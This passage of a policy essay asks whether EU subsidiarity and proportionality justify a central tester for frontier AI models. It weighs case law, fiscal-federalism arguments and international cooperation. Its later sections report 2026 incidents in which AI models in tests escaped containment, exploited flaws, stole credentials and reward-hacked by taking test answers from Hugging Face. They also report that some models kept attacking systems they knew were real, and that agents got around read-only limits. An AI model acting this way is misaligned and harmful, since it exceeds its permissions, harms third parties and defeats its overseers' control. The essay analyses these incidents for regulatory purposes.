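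The Court rarely weighs Union aims against national autonomy in this way. In the Estonian case, it said it would overturn the legislators' choice only if the measure was "manifestly inappropriate" to its objective. In a 1992 case about Sunday trading in Stoke-on-Trent, it did speak of weighing a national interest against the free movement of goods. It changed its approach soon afterwards, and Davies reports a widespread view that it did so partly to avoid such decisions. He also blames the Member States, which tended to complain about lost autonomy under subsidiarity and use proportionality only for arguments about efficiency.

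Proportionality has protected individuals more effectively. In 2014, the Court annulled the Data Retention Directive, which required telecommunications companies to store customers' data, because it interfered too much with privacy. A developer that had to hand over its model's weights might therefore have a better chance in court than a government that wanted to keep its testers.

Even if the Court did weigh national autonomy, central testing might survive, because national AI institutes are only a few years old, whereas contract law and schools have centuries of history. A government could also keep its institute for security purposes while the AI Office ran the official test. Supporters of national testing would do better to rely on the second part of the principle, since national tests under a common standard are an obvious milder alternative. They would still have to show that these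 tests were about as good as central ones.

### Testing the objective first

Weber, who teaches international business law at Saarland University, tries to repair the subsidiarity test. He proposes that lawyers examine the objective before the two treaty conditions. The objective would have to be important enough, judged by the Union's aims in Article 3 TEU, to justify reducing differences between the Member States. Its uniform elements also must not defeat the purpose of subsidiarity, which Weber takes to be protecting those differences. If the objective failed this first step, the Union could not act.

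His method is to remove the uniform elements from the objective and then ask whether what remains requires them. If a less uniform objective would achieve the same thing, the Union should prefer it. Among the wordings above, the method reduces "uniform testing across the Union" to "testing". The official would then have to show that only uniform tests could find dangerous models reliably, which is a factual claim that someone could check. "No dangerous model released untested" would be easier to defend, because it requires every model to be tested but not in the same way. "Each government knows the risks it faces" contains nothing uniform to remove.

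Weber applies these steps to each part of a law separately, from its general aims down to its detailed measures. Keeping models on the European market safe might be a legitimate general aim, and evaluating them before release might be a legitimate way to pursue it. The drafters would still have to justify a rule requiring AI Office staff to run the biological tests.

Weber also denies that an objective is legitimate just because its subject crosses borders, since almost every rule has at least indirect effects in other countries. In such cases he accepts uniformity only where it is made unavoidable by legal or factual circumstances that the Union and its Member States do not fully control. A model's ability to spread through the internet might be such a circumstance, but it would justify a uniform duty to test more readily than it would justify having a single tester. Weber adds that the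 Member States normally carry out Union law, so enforcement problems do not in principle justify moving power to the Union, though he treats banking supervision as an exception. The Commission's exclusive power over frontier models is hard to reconcile with his general rule.

Weber's proposal has some weaknesses. Judges would have to rank the Union's aims by importance, a kind of political decision they try to avoid. Weber accepts aims that directly secure the functioning of the internal market as weighty, and gives the Digital Services Act as an example, so a law on AI models could probably meet that requirement easily. He also accepts a "level playing field" where the market needs it but rejects a "one size fits all" solution, and a competent drafter would describe uniform testing as a level playing field for developers.

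The case law also limits what the test can decide. Weber reports that scholars generally agree the Union cannot make uniformity its direct aim, because the test would then have no purpose. Yet the Court has repeatedly accepted harmonisation as an objective, and in the Estonian case it refused to apply the subsidiarity test to each provision separately. Weber leaves open whether choosing an illegitimate objective would be only a legal error or would mean that the Union had no competence to act.

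### Closer review of the reasons

The Court could leave the choice of objectives to the legislators and look harder at their evidence. Estonia asked for something like this when it complained that nobody had properly justified the provisions it contested. The Court answered that, if a law makes its essential objective clear, it would be excessive to require specific reasons for every technical choice. It added that Estonia had taken part in the negotiations and so could not claim ignorance of the reasons. This second point is unconvincing as a general rule, because every Member State takes part in the negotiations and so none could complain. The duty to give reasons also exists for national parliaments and the public, who do not take part.

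Supporters of closer review can draw on the menthol ruling. If legislators need a detailed statement, the Court could check whether it compares the proposed measure with a serious national alternative. For central testing, the Commission would have to compare an AI Office laboratory with, say, three national institutes that accepted each other's results. It could estimate the staff each option needed, the delay to releases and the risk that each would miss a dangerous ability. The judges would only have to decide whether the Commission had examined both options, not which was better. The Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act would have failed this kind of review because it had two sentences on subsidiarity and no impact assessment.

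The Commission could produce a long comparison that favoured the answer it had already chosen, but opponents could then attack particular figures, which is harder to do with a formula. A more practical problem is that legislators can add central powers after the Commission has finished its assessment, as they did with the AI Act. The Court would therefore have to require a new assessment for major amendments.

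Annulling a testing law could also leave people without protection while the legislators wrote better reasons. The Court can avoid this by keeping an annulled law in force temporarily, so a ruling might require the Union to justify its choice of tester within a year or two while testing continues.

### A test for legislators

Some lawyers think subsidiarity is so vague and political that legislators, not judges, should apply it. Granat, in *Subsidiarity as a Principle of EU Governance*, calls it the pre-eminent organising principle for allocating powers among the EU's levels of government. No law has ever been struck down for breaching it, so that description seems apt only if the principle has its main effect before laws are adopted. In the menthol case, the Court noted that national parliaments carry out the first review of compliance, at a political level.

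There is some evidence for this view, partly from Davies, who credits thinking about subsidiarity with a major role in the Union's move away from over-detailed harmonisation in the decade before 2006. Ritzer, Ruttloff and Linhart, however, also writing in 2006, judged in *How to Sharpen a Dull Sword* that the principle had changed little in European legal practice. They looked to better procedures because the conditions themselves were so vague. The Lisbon Treaty's yellow and orange cards later provided such a procedure.

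Davies doubts that legislators are much better at applying the principle than judges. Under the Commission's 2005 impact assessment guidelines, officials defined the problem, and broadly the outcome they wanted, before they considered subsidiarity. They then judged national action by whether it would produce that outcome and serve other Union goals. The guidelines did not tell them to weigh national autonomy. Davies therefore calls subsidiarity a "masking principle", which makes a centralising Union appear to be decentralising.

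Weber finds similar habits in more recent laws. He thinks the institutions often rely on whichever of the two conditions suits them and then make a general political judgement. In the 2024 directive on companies' supply chains, for example, the legislators gave subsidiarity reasons for promoting sustainable development but none for greatly extending companies' legal duties, which was also an aim of the law.

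The subsidiarity principle will not restrain legislators who prefer to ignore it, but their opponents can still use it during negotiations. If the Commission proposed a central AI tester, a national parliament or a minister in the Council could insist that the Commission state its objective as the danger it wants to prevent, without including its preferred institution. They could then ask which dangerous abilities national institutes would miss, and why an EU team would find them.

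## The case that the Union is also too small

The cross-border argument for moving testing from member states to the Union is that a user in Lisbon can turn a model against a hospital in Vienna, and Portugal's testers cannot protect Austrians. But a user in Jakarta can do the same with a model that no European authority has ever tested, which suggests that the Union's testers could not fully protect Austrians either. The argument may therefore prove too much, because it also supports moving testing beyond the Union.

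This objection is stronger because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, where EU inspectors have no right to enter their sites. The AI Office cannot stop a company in Shenzhen from publishing a model's weights. A check on models entering the European market would also have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in.

This objection extends general reasoning about spillovers. The governments that want global cooperation do not seem to have connected it to Article 5(3), but some have endorsed its main premise. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models alone, which presumably applies to the Union too. The leaders of nine countries, including France, Britain, Japan and Canada, signed it in Paris on 9 November 2026, together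 with nine companies.

The objection is strongest where harm from outside the Union is about as serious as harm that crosses its internal borders. For most products, harm from outside is less serious, because goods move freely between Member States but customs officers can stop them at the external border. An EU ban on a model would similarly keep companies from selling it to European customers. But it would do little against an attacker abroad who used the model on a European target, which is one of the main dangers testers look for.

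### Better than the Member States or good enough

Both conditions in Article 5(3) compare only the Member States with the Union. Officials who apply them do not have to consider whether the United Nations, the G7 or a group of countries with good laboratories would do better than either. Requiring this would be odd, since the Union cannot assign a task to the rest of the world by adopting a directive.

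The article also sets different standards for the two levels. The Member States must be able to achieve the objective "sufficiently", while the Union only has to do better than they can. Suppose, using invented figures, that separate national institutes would catch 30 of every 100 dangerous models before anyone used them against people in the Union, a Union tester would catch 60, and a worldwide system would catch 95. Most people would call 30 insufficient, and 60 is clearly better, so both conditions for Union action would hold even though the Union would still miss 40 of every 100 dangerous models.

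A law can therefore pass the subsidiarity test without being good enough to keep people safe. An opponent also could not get a central tester struck down in court just by showing that it would miss many dangers. Proportionality requires a measure to help achieve its objective, and catching 60 models instead of 30 does that.

The objection has more force when legislators choose the objective. "No dangerous model released untested" does not specify where the release takes place. The Union can achieve this objective by law in the European market, but not worldwide. A candid official would limit the objective to the European market and admit that this leaves out models used against Europeans from abroad.

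Global cooperation could weaken the Union's case for running the tests. If a worldwide system gave France and Latvia reliable results for every new model, neither would need a Union laboratory to know the risks it faced. But, as with mutual recognition, it is uncertain whether the objective would then count as achieved "by the Member States".

### What governments want from a wider body

In September 2026, a group of national leaders and the president of the European Commission proposed dividing the work among several levels. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three demands, each addressed to different actors:

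- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should develop and coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
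- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The Union is a regional organisation, so it would mainly handle standards and transparency. The leaders left testing to companies and qualified evaluators rather than asking the Union to do it. Those evaluators could be private firms, national institutes or the AI Office. The leaders also did not name anyone to decide whether a model may be released, although "mandatory" testing needs an authority that can enforce it. The possible world body would set standards and support verification, which might mean checking others' tests rather than running its own.

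Von der Leyen's signature on this text makes it harder for the Commission to argue that cross-border risk justifies action only at Union level, though it does not commit the Commission to a particular reading of subsidiarity.

Finland's list of 21 September has signatories from 20 countries, eight of them EU Member States: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. Stanciuc counted 21 countries the next day, when the Dutch government published the call. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) describes the United States as rejecting any push to regulate the technology at the time. The signatories wanted a wider body largely because the Union and its members cannot control developers elsewhere, but it lacked the support of the United States and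 China, the two governments that could control most of those developers.

France, Britain and Japan did sign the Paris Declaration seven weeks later, and it too leaves a large role to national governments. The signatories want a common framework for evaluation, with shared technical standards and tools, and they agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. But "competent national authorities" are to set or recognise the safety standards that companies follow, and to oversee those companies. Nine governments thus accepted that the risks were global but did not propose a global tester. Someone who favours national testing under common rules could cite this as a precedent, though a fairly weak one because the declaration is not binding.

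Canada has gone further than most governments by proposing a global Technology Stability Board. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already talked to his counterparts in September about an organisation to tackle AI safety (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney has promoted the board abroad (Global News, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*), and in November he called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk" (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’*, 2026). On 3 December, Solomon told reporters at a cybersecurity conference that something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

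The board's name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired. That body brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, and makes recommendations that its members carry out themselves. If Canada has something similar in mind, the new board would coordinate testers rather than replace them, and could coexist with either a Union laboratory or several national ones. In their November letter to the European Council, the civil-society groups asked the EU to back the board, as Uuk reports, and also to strengthen its own verification, so they evidently saw no conflict between the two.

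Von der Leyen made a similar call on 16 September, when she told the European Parliament that she wanted international collaboration on testing and evaluating frontier models. The News International expected her to invite Canada and Britain, which are both outside the Union. Britain has the best-known testing institute in Europe, so her plan implies that some of the expertise the Union needs is outside its borders.

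On 1 December, Hungary's minister, Zoltán Tanács, called for an international agreement. Luxembourg's Elisabeth Margue voiced support for cooperation on AI the same day (Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Voices Support for Competitive European Satellite Solution, AI Cooperation* (2026)). Tanács saw a stronger Union as a way to reach a wider agreement, so he would probably not regard the Union's limited size as an objection. The UN's secretary-general had urged countries to establish safeguards within a year (Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026)).

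### The network of national institutes

Governments already have an international network of testing bodies, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which they established in November 2024. Its members include the AI Office, which represents the Union, and national bodies from countries such as Britain, Japan, Canada and Australia. The European Office of Cyprus' *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* lists four initial priorities, which are research, testing, common approaches to interpreting results, and the inclusion of countries at all stages of development. Members were to run joint tests and exchange insights from their own evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves each government free to withhold results.

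CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the members narrowed this programme to the science of measuring and evaluating advanced AI at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. They also renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". Britain took over as coordinator the same month. In the announcement by its technology ministry, DSIT (2025), Adam Beaumont, interim director of the AI Security Institute, argued that evaluation had to be global because developers build and deploy these systems globally. This is the cross-border argument again, but Beaumont used it to support a network of separate institutes.

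The network has published at least three joint testing exercises. One, from February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reports that Singapore, Japan and Britain led the exercise, and that Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part. A network suits this work because a single laboratory would struggle to find testers fluent in every language.

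The third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Participants from the same nine members tried to align their methods for testing whether agents leak sensitive information, assist fraud or pose a cybersecurity threat (UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*). The AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025)). The AI Office can therefore do such technical work alongside national institutes, including France's, which took part separately.

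These exercises have mainly produced better methods. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, gives the purpose of the July exercise as building better, shared ways to test agents. Neither exercise was meant to decide whether a company could release a new model, and neither required participants to accept one another's results. The United States and China do not appear among the participants in either exercise.

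The network is thus some evidence that several governments can develop a test standard together without a central laboratory. It is much weaker evidence that they could examine every frontier model in the few weeks before its release. The Paris Declaration gave the network a role in making evaluation methods and results more comparable, which would make it easier for one country to rely on another's test. It gave the network no authority to obtain a model from an unwilling developer.

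### What the Union can do that a wider body cannot

Supporters of Union action can accept that a worldwide system would be better but reply that none exists. A world body with real powers would need the agreement of the United States and China, and dangerous models may arrive before it is set up. The Union already has a law, a supervisor and a court. If the only choice this year is between 27 national systems and one European system, the advantages of a worldwide system are a poor reason to reject the European one.

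The Union can also require developers, including those based elsewhere, to have a model tested before they offer it in the European market. A developer in California would have to weigh the cost of the test against the loss of its European customers. If testers found a flaw in a safeguard, the developer might fix it everywhere, since maintaining two versions of a model costs more than maintaining one. People outside Europe would then benefit too. But the developer could release the model in Europe later than elsewhere, or not at all, and an attacker abroad could still use it.

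Finally, the Union can represent its members in a wider body. It takes part in G7 meetings, and the AI Office belongs to the network of institutes. Small countries without a testing institute would otherwise have little influence over a global standard. EU law may also require joint representation. Under Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, only the Union may conclude an international agreement that could affect its common rules. An agreement on testing commercial models could well affect the AI Act. To the extent that it did, the Union's competence would be exclusive and the subsidiarity test would not apply to the agreement.

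These replies are persuasive about the Union's legal powers, but its record with foreign developers is less impressive. By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor. Its power to compel answers is an advantage, because no national institute in the Union had that power under the AI Act. But four months after its enforcement powers began, the Commission was still mostly asking questions, and the open letter was still urging it to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

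Four months is a short time to judge a regulator, and a careful investigation has to start with questions. The Union's dealings with the American government are more worrying. Uuk, summarising the Financial Times, reports that Brussels had failed to persuade President Trump to support a global pact on AI. The Commission renewed its efforts after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and von der Leyen expected working with Congress to take time. The threat of exclusion from the European market is also useless when Washington cuts off access, as it temporarily did in June by barring foreigners from two Anthropic models (B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026)).

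The Union has not taken a common position either. Only eight Member States were on Finland's list in September. Three signed the Paris Declaration, and the Commission did not. EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November. According to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), European Council president António Costa stressed the importance of supervision and international cooperation there, but the leaders will not return to the subject until February 2027. That is slow, given that the Union's main supposed advantage over a world body is that it can act now.

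European governments could reduce their dependence on foreign developers by building their own frontier models. Several have agreed to set up a European Future AI Lab jointly with companies, with more than €1 billion in initial funding and a planned start in the second quarter of 2027 (Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*). EU testers would have much easier access to this lab than to one in California. Even if the lab succeeded, Europeans would still be exposed to models that other companies build and other governments supervise.

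The Union will therefore probably need test results from abroad, whichever body tests models within the Union. A European law could let the AI Office accept a British or Japanese institute's report if the institute followed an agreed method and the Office could repeat any doubtful test. This would make sensible use of scarce testers, but it would also weaken the case for a central laboratory, because the Commission would have to explain why it could rely on a test from London but not on one from Paris.

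## Whether cross-border harm requires a central tester

Frontier AI has three kinds of cross-border spillover. A model can harm people in a country that never approved it, one country's test can inform all the other governments, and companies sell the same model throughout the Union. The Amsterdam guideline on transnational aspects did not distinguish between these spillovers, but they are reasons to centralise different tasks, and none of them alone is much reason to centralise running the tests.

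### Harm, knowledge and the product

Suppose Irish testers pass a model that writes effective malware, and criminals use it to shut down a port in Estonia. Estonia's own tests could not have prevented this, so Estonia needs Ireland to test carefully and act on what it finds. Cross-border harm is therefore a reason for a common minimum standard and a common decision on release, or at least a right to object. Who employs the testers matters much less, because a good Irish test protects the port just as well as a good test by the AI Office.

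Any number of governments can use the same test report, but the state that paid for it may prefer not to share it, for example to protect a domestic company. These are reasons to require states to share results under Union law and to test each model only once, but not to prefer one competent tester over another.

Separate national release decisions could also obstruct trade. If Germany blocked a model that Spain allowed, the developer would have to turn away German customers, and companies that had built the model into their own software could no longer sell that software in Germany. This obstacle would be removed if member states applied a common standard, accepted each other's test results and followed a single release decision.

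| Task | Harm that crosses borders | Knowledge that crosses borders | A product that crosses borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the test standard | Strong reason to centralise: a lax standard exposes other states | Moderate: governments can reuse results more easily if methods match | Strong: developers face one set of demands |
| Running the tests | Weak: a good test protects everyone, whoever runs it | Weak: one test is enough, but any competent body can run it | Weak: developers need one accepted result, not one particular laboratory |
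| Deciding what follows from the results | Strong: one lenient decision affects all states | Weak: governments can draw different conclusions from one report | Strong: conflicting decisions divide the market |
| Sharing the results | Moderate: governments need warning of a danger | Strong: the state that paid has little reason to share | Weak |

Supporters of central testing can object that Estonia cannot tell a good Irish test from a bad one. If so, cross-border harm would be a reason to centralise the tests as well. But this objection depends on how hard it is to check a tester's work, which is a separate question from whether harm crosses borders.

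### Oates's decentralisation theorem

Economists' standard way of weighing spillovers against the advantages of local choice comes from Wallace Oates's *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). His decentralisation theorem assumes that a service benefits only the people in the area that provides it, and that central and local governments can supply it at the same cost. Under those assumptions, letting each area choose its own amount is at least as efficient as having a central government supply one uniform amount to all. For example, Finland needs a lot of snow clearing and Malta needs none, so any uniform amount would give Finland too little or Malta too much.

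The proof is short. Let *Bᵢ(q)* be the benefit that area *i* gets from an amount *q* of the service, and *C(q)* the cost. The local government chooses the amount *qᵢ\** that makes *Bᵢ(q) − C(q)* as large as possible. For any uniform amount *q̄*, it follows that

*Bᵢ(qᵢ\*) − C(qᵢ\*) ≥ Bᵢ(q̄) − C(q̄)*

in every area, and therefore also for all the areas added together. Given the assumptions, the theorem is almost trivial, so any real dispute is about whether the assumptions hold.

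Spillovers are the main exception. A local government counts the benefits to its own residents but ignores those to outsiders, so it spends too little. A central government would count both, but in Oates's account it would also provide the same service everywhere. The better level of government depends on whether more is lost by ignoring benefits to outsiders or by providing a uniform service that fits local needs poorly. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate later dropped the assumption that a central government must supply the same amount everywhere. An EU laboratory could likewise vary its tests by language or power grid.

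Oates's reasoning offers little support for leaving tests of a model's dangerous abilities entirely to member states. When a small country tests a model, almost all the benefit goes to people elsewhere. Preferences also hardly differ between countries, since Finns and Greeks both want to know whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent. Like the argument from self-government, Oates's reasoning supports local choice more strongly for release decisions than for testing.

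But Oates did not conclude that a central government must provide every service with spillovers. One remedy he discussed was a matching grant, in which the central government pays part of the cost and the local government still provides the service. A numerical example can help show whether this could work for testing.

### Who would pay for a 10-million-euro test

Suppose a thorough test of a new model costs €10 million and allows authorities to avert some harm. Harm is weighted by its probability, so a 1% chance of preventing a €3 billion cyberattack counts as €30 million. The cost and the amounts of harm are invented. Suppose also that harm falls on Member States in proportion to their GDP. Germany has the largest share of the Union's GDP, about 24%, and the average share among the 27 states is 3.7%.

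| | Test averts €100 million of harm | Test averts €30 million of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's gain before costs | €24 million | €7.2 million |
| An average state's gain before costs | €3.7 million | €1.1 million |
| Germany's result if it pays for the test alone | €14 million gain | €2.8 million loss |
| The Union's result as a whole | €90 million gain | €20 million gain |

If the test averts €100 million of harm, Germany will pay for it even if nobody else contributes. The other 26 states free-ride on the remaining €76 million of protection, but the test still happens. Germany may still test less thoroughly than would be best for the Union. If a second round of tests cost another €10 million and averted another €30 million of harm, it would save Germany only €7.2 million, so Germany would stop after the first.

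If the test averts only €30 million in harm, no state will run it alone, although the Union would gain €20 million on net. National governments acting separately would therefore forgo a worthwhile test, which is as clear a case of insufficiency as a spillover argument can provide.

A state that bears a share *s* of the harm gains from testing alone only if *s* times the harm averted exceeds the cost of testing. Germany would test once the harm averted passed about €42 million, while an average state would need €270 million. For the Union as a whole, testing is worthwhile above €10 million. The danger that no state tests therefore applies mainly to models for which testing would avert between €10 million and €42 million of harm. That range changes with the type of harm. A pathogen would probably do damage in proportion to population, so Germany, with about 19% of the Union's population, would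 test alone only above roughly €53 million.

This weakens the argument that catastrophic risk calls for central testing. States have the least incentive to test for moderate dangers, but if a test could avert billions of euros of expected harm, even an average state would have good reason to pay for it. The spillover would still be huge, but it would leave the model untested only if every government waited for another to go first or none had the skill to test it.

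A cost-sharing agreement solves the €30 million case without a central tester. A national institute can run the test, and each state can pay in proportion to the harm it would bear. Germany would then pay €2.4 million for €7.2 million of protection, and an average state would pay €370,000 for €1.1 million. Every government would get three euros of protection for each euro it pays. Spillovers therefore justify joint action, but they do not yet show that a Union laboratory is needed.

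Walzenbach and Alleweldt (2021) see fewer options for national governments. They write in *Varieties of European Subsidiarity* that when Member States cannot achieve the objectives of a proposed action, "their only option is to turn to the Union". But in the example, the states can also turn to one another. Walzenbach and Alleweldt also mention that governments can form associations for particular purposes, and they cite the political scientist Robert Dahl's advice to choose the smallest association that can deal with a matter satisfactorily. Dahl added that a larger one may work better but has additional drawbacks, including people's sense of powerlessness.

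An association of just two states, France and Germany, would be enough here. France produces about 16% of the Union's GDP, so the two would together gain €12 million from a test that costs €10 million. France would have to pay at least €2.8 million to make the test worthwhile for Germany, and it would not pay more than €4.8 million. Any contribution in between leaves both better off, even if the other 25 states pay nothing. The two countries agreed a partnership in July 2026 that covers best practices and expertise, but it would need a testing budget to work this way.

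Oates's matching grant gives a similar result through the EU budget. Germany receives 24% of the benefit, so the Union would pay the other 76% of the cost. Germany would then compare 24% of the harm averted with 24% of the cost, so it would run the test exactly when the harm averted across the Union exceeded the full cost. Most of the EU budget already comes from contributions based on national income, so the Union has a cost-sharing formula that it can enforce. The Union would fund the tests, and national testers could still run them.

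### How an agreement could fail

The example assumes that governments keep their promises. In the €30 million case, an average state that dropped out would save €370,000 and keep its €1.1 million of protection, as long as the others kept paying. The other members could withhold the test report from it, but it would still be protected if the report led a developer to fix a safeguard or cancel a release. Each state therefore has a reason to leave, and the agreement collapses once the remaining members bear less than a third of the harm, because they would then gain less than the €10 million they would have to pay.

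Bargaining is another problem, because if contributions depend on how much each country stands to lose, each government has a reason to understate its exposure. A government might claim, for example, that its hospitals use little vulnerable software, and the others would find this hard to disprove. Negotiations could easily last longer than the few weeks before a release. A standing formula based on GDP avoids most of these problems, but it is somewhat unfair to countries that really are less exposed.

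Suppose a Union laboratory cost €12 million per test because the Union had to duplicate equipment that national institutes already owned. In the €30 million case, it would produce a net gain of €18 million, compared with €20 million under a perfect agreement among states. If the agreement broke down for one model in ten and nobody tested that model, the agreement's average gain would fall to €18 million per model. If bargaining cost another €1 million per model, a breakdown for one model in 20 would cancel the agreement's advantage. If bargaining cost more than €2 million per model, the Union laboratory would be better even if the agreement never broke down.

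With these numbers, small failures could change the result, though nobody knows the real figures. Governments would still bargain if the Union ran a laboratory, since they also argue over the EU budget. Union law could also make states' contributions to an agreement compulsory.

Poor work is harder to deal with than late payment, because the host institute receives the full contribution however carefully it tests, and the other governments may not notice careless work. Economists call this problem moral hazard. A Union laboratory might have less incentive to favour a particular national company, but it too could do poor work for a fixed budget. The argument for a central tester is strongest if governments can't monitor one another's testers but can monitor a common one. Supporters would need evidence of this beyond the fact that harm crosses borders.

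### The attack on Hugging Face

In several incidents in 2026, AI systems caused harm far from the company that ran them. These incidents are weaker support for pre-deployment testing, because much of the harm occurred while developers were testing their models.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) says it reduced the models' tendency to refuse and left out the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests because it wanted to estimate their maximum ability. The test machines had no direct internet access and could install software only through an intermediate server.

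The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and used it to start moving through OpenAI's research network, until they reached a machine with an internet connection. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They used stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws to run code on the company's servers, and took the solutions from its main database. They also got into accounts on four other online services. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity.

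Hugging Face is a New York company with French founders and an office in Paris, and OpenAI did not say whether any of the affected servers were in the EU. Uuk reports, however, that the civil-society groups that wrote to the European Council in November argued that capable AI systems had attacked European IT systems in incidents where their developers lost control of them.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identifies an internal research model as the main driver of the attack. OpenAI never intended to release that model, so no developer or authority would have scheduled a release test for it. Britain's AI Security Institute did evaluate the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI cites the institute's finding that such models can increasingly sustain complex hacking operations over long periods. A national institute was therefore able to measure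 this ability.

OpenAI already expected the model to be highly skilled at hacking, but failed to contain it. According to Axios, OpenAI's investigation also found that training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour, as agents in one training run increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings. Someone monitoring the training could have raised the alarm weeks earlier.

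That person could have worked for a national institute or for the AI Office. Gaining access to OpenAI would have been the greater difficulty, and the Union has more leverage over the company than Latvia or even Germany does. The attack therefore supports a Union right of access during development more than a Union staff of testers.

### Three break-ins during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of these runs, the earliest from April, had led to unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that helps run such tests.

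In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it identified the system as real, but this did not make it stop.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages, and the model used credentials from that system to go further into the company's network. The model had not chosen this company as a target or known that it existed. The package could have harmed anyone who ran it, in any country, which makes this an especially clear example of cross-border harm.

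In the last incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic did not say where the three organisations were based. It thinks the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attacks. If so, testing the finished product might have found nothing wrong, because the danger came from models without those safeguards. Testing the models' underlying behaviour might have been more useful. Testers could build a simulated network, plant signs that one of its machines is real, and see whether the model stops. Any competent institute could run this test, and the result would hardly depend on whether the institute was in Brussels or Warsaw.

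Irregular's involvement also complicates the case for outside testing in general. An independent evaluator can find what a developer misses, but it adds another environment from which a model can reach the internet. Britain's institute had a similar accident in the same month.

OpenAI's disclosure helped Anthropic find break-ins that might otherwise have stayed hidden for much longer. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, two days after the disclosure, and identified all three incidents by the next day. The two victims it had managed to contact by 30 July had noticed nothing. This is some of the best evidence for centralising the exchange of incident reports, since a warning from one developer can help all the others and no single government is sure to receive it.

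### The German website

The clearest case of harm inside the Union happened in May. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), thousands of OpenAI agents accessed a wiki belonging to a group of German software developers. The agents had permission only to read the site, but they got around the restrictions and posted about 18,000 messages, apparently to gather tips for the program they were working under.

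If the agents were part of an internal training run, a release test would have come too late or not at all. If they were running on a model about to go on the market, testers could have looked for this behaviour by giving agents read-only access to a copy of a website. A German institute would have had strong reason to run such a test. But neither Germany nor the Commission was ready in May. Germany decided to create its institute only in June, and the Commission could not enforce the rules for frontier models until August.

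The harm in these incidents came from American companies' systems. No Member State had approved a dangerous model that then hurt people in another, so the incidents do not directly support the argument that one careless national tester endangers the rest of the Union. They do show that a country cannot rely on its borders for protection, but supporters of a global body would point out that the Union cannot either.

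### What the Commission asked

Both companies informed the Commission about their incidents before they went public, EU officials told reporters, according to a July story carried by Euronext. The Commission also received a report from OpenAI about the German website. The Union thus already acts as a single point of contact, at least when developers are willing to use it. In August it sent its first formal information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). If each of the 27 governments had written to 30 companies, the companies would have had 810 letters to answer. The better-achievement condition is therefore easy to meet for gathering information from developers.

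The Commission sent its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after the AI Office considered the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that the Commission asked about security (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), external evaluation, and how developers monitor the use of their models. These questions are sensible because containment and monitoring had failed in the summer's incidents. According to the European Commission, the AI Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, whether people can still monitor new models, and what happens when AI improves itself.

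Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that Virkkunen has also urged companies to release their newest models only after successful safety tests. That advice does not cover research models that a company never plans to release.

The Commission's later question about where the EU had been affected matters most for subsidiarity. By the autumn, the Commission still needed the developers to tell it which European organisations they had harmed. A national authority would have been in a worse position, because a victim may not notice an attack and a company in California holds the records. The EU would fix much of this, without moving any testing to the EU level, if it required developers to report such incidents and the AI Office to pass the reports to the governments concerned.

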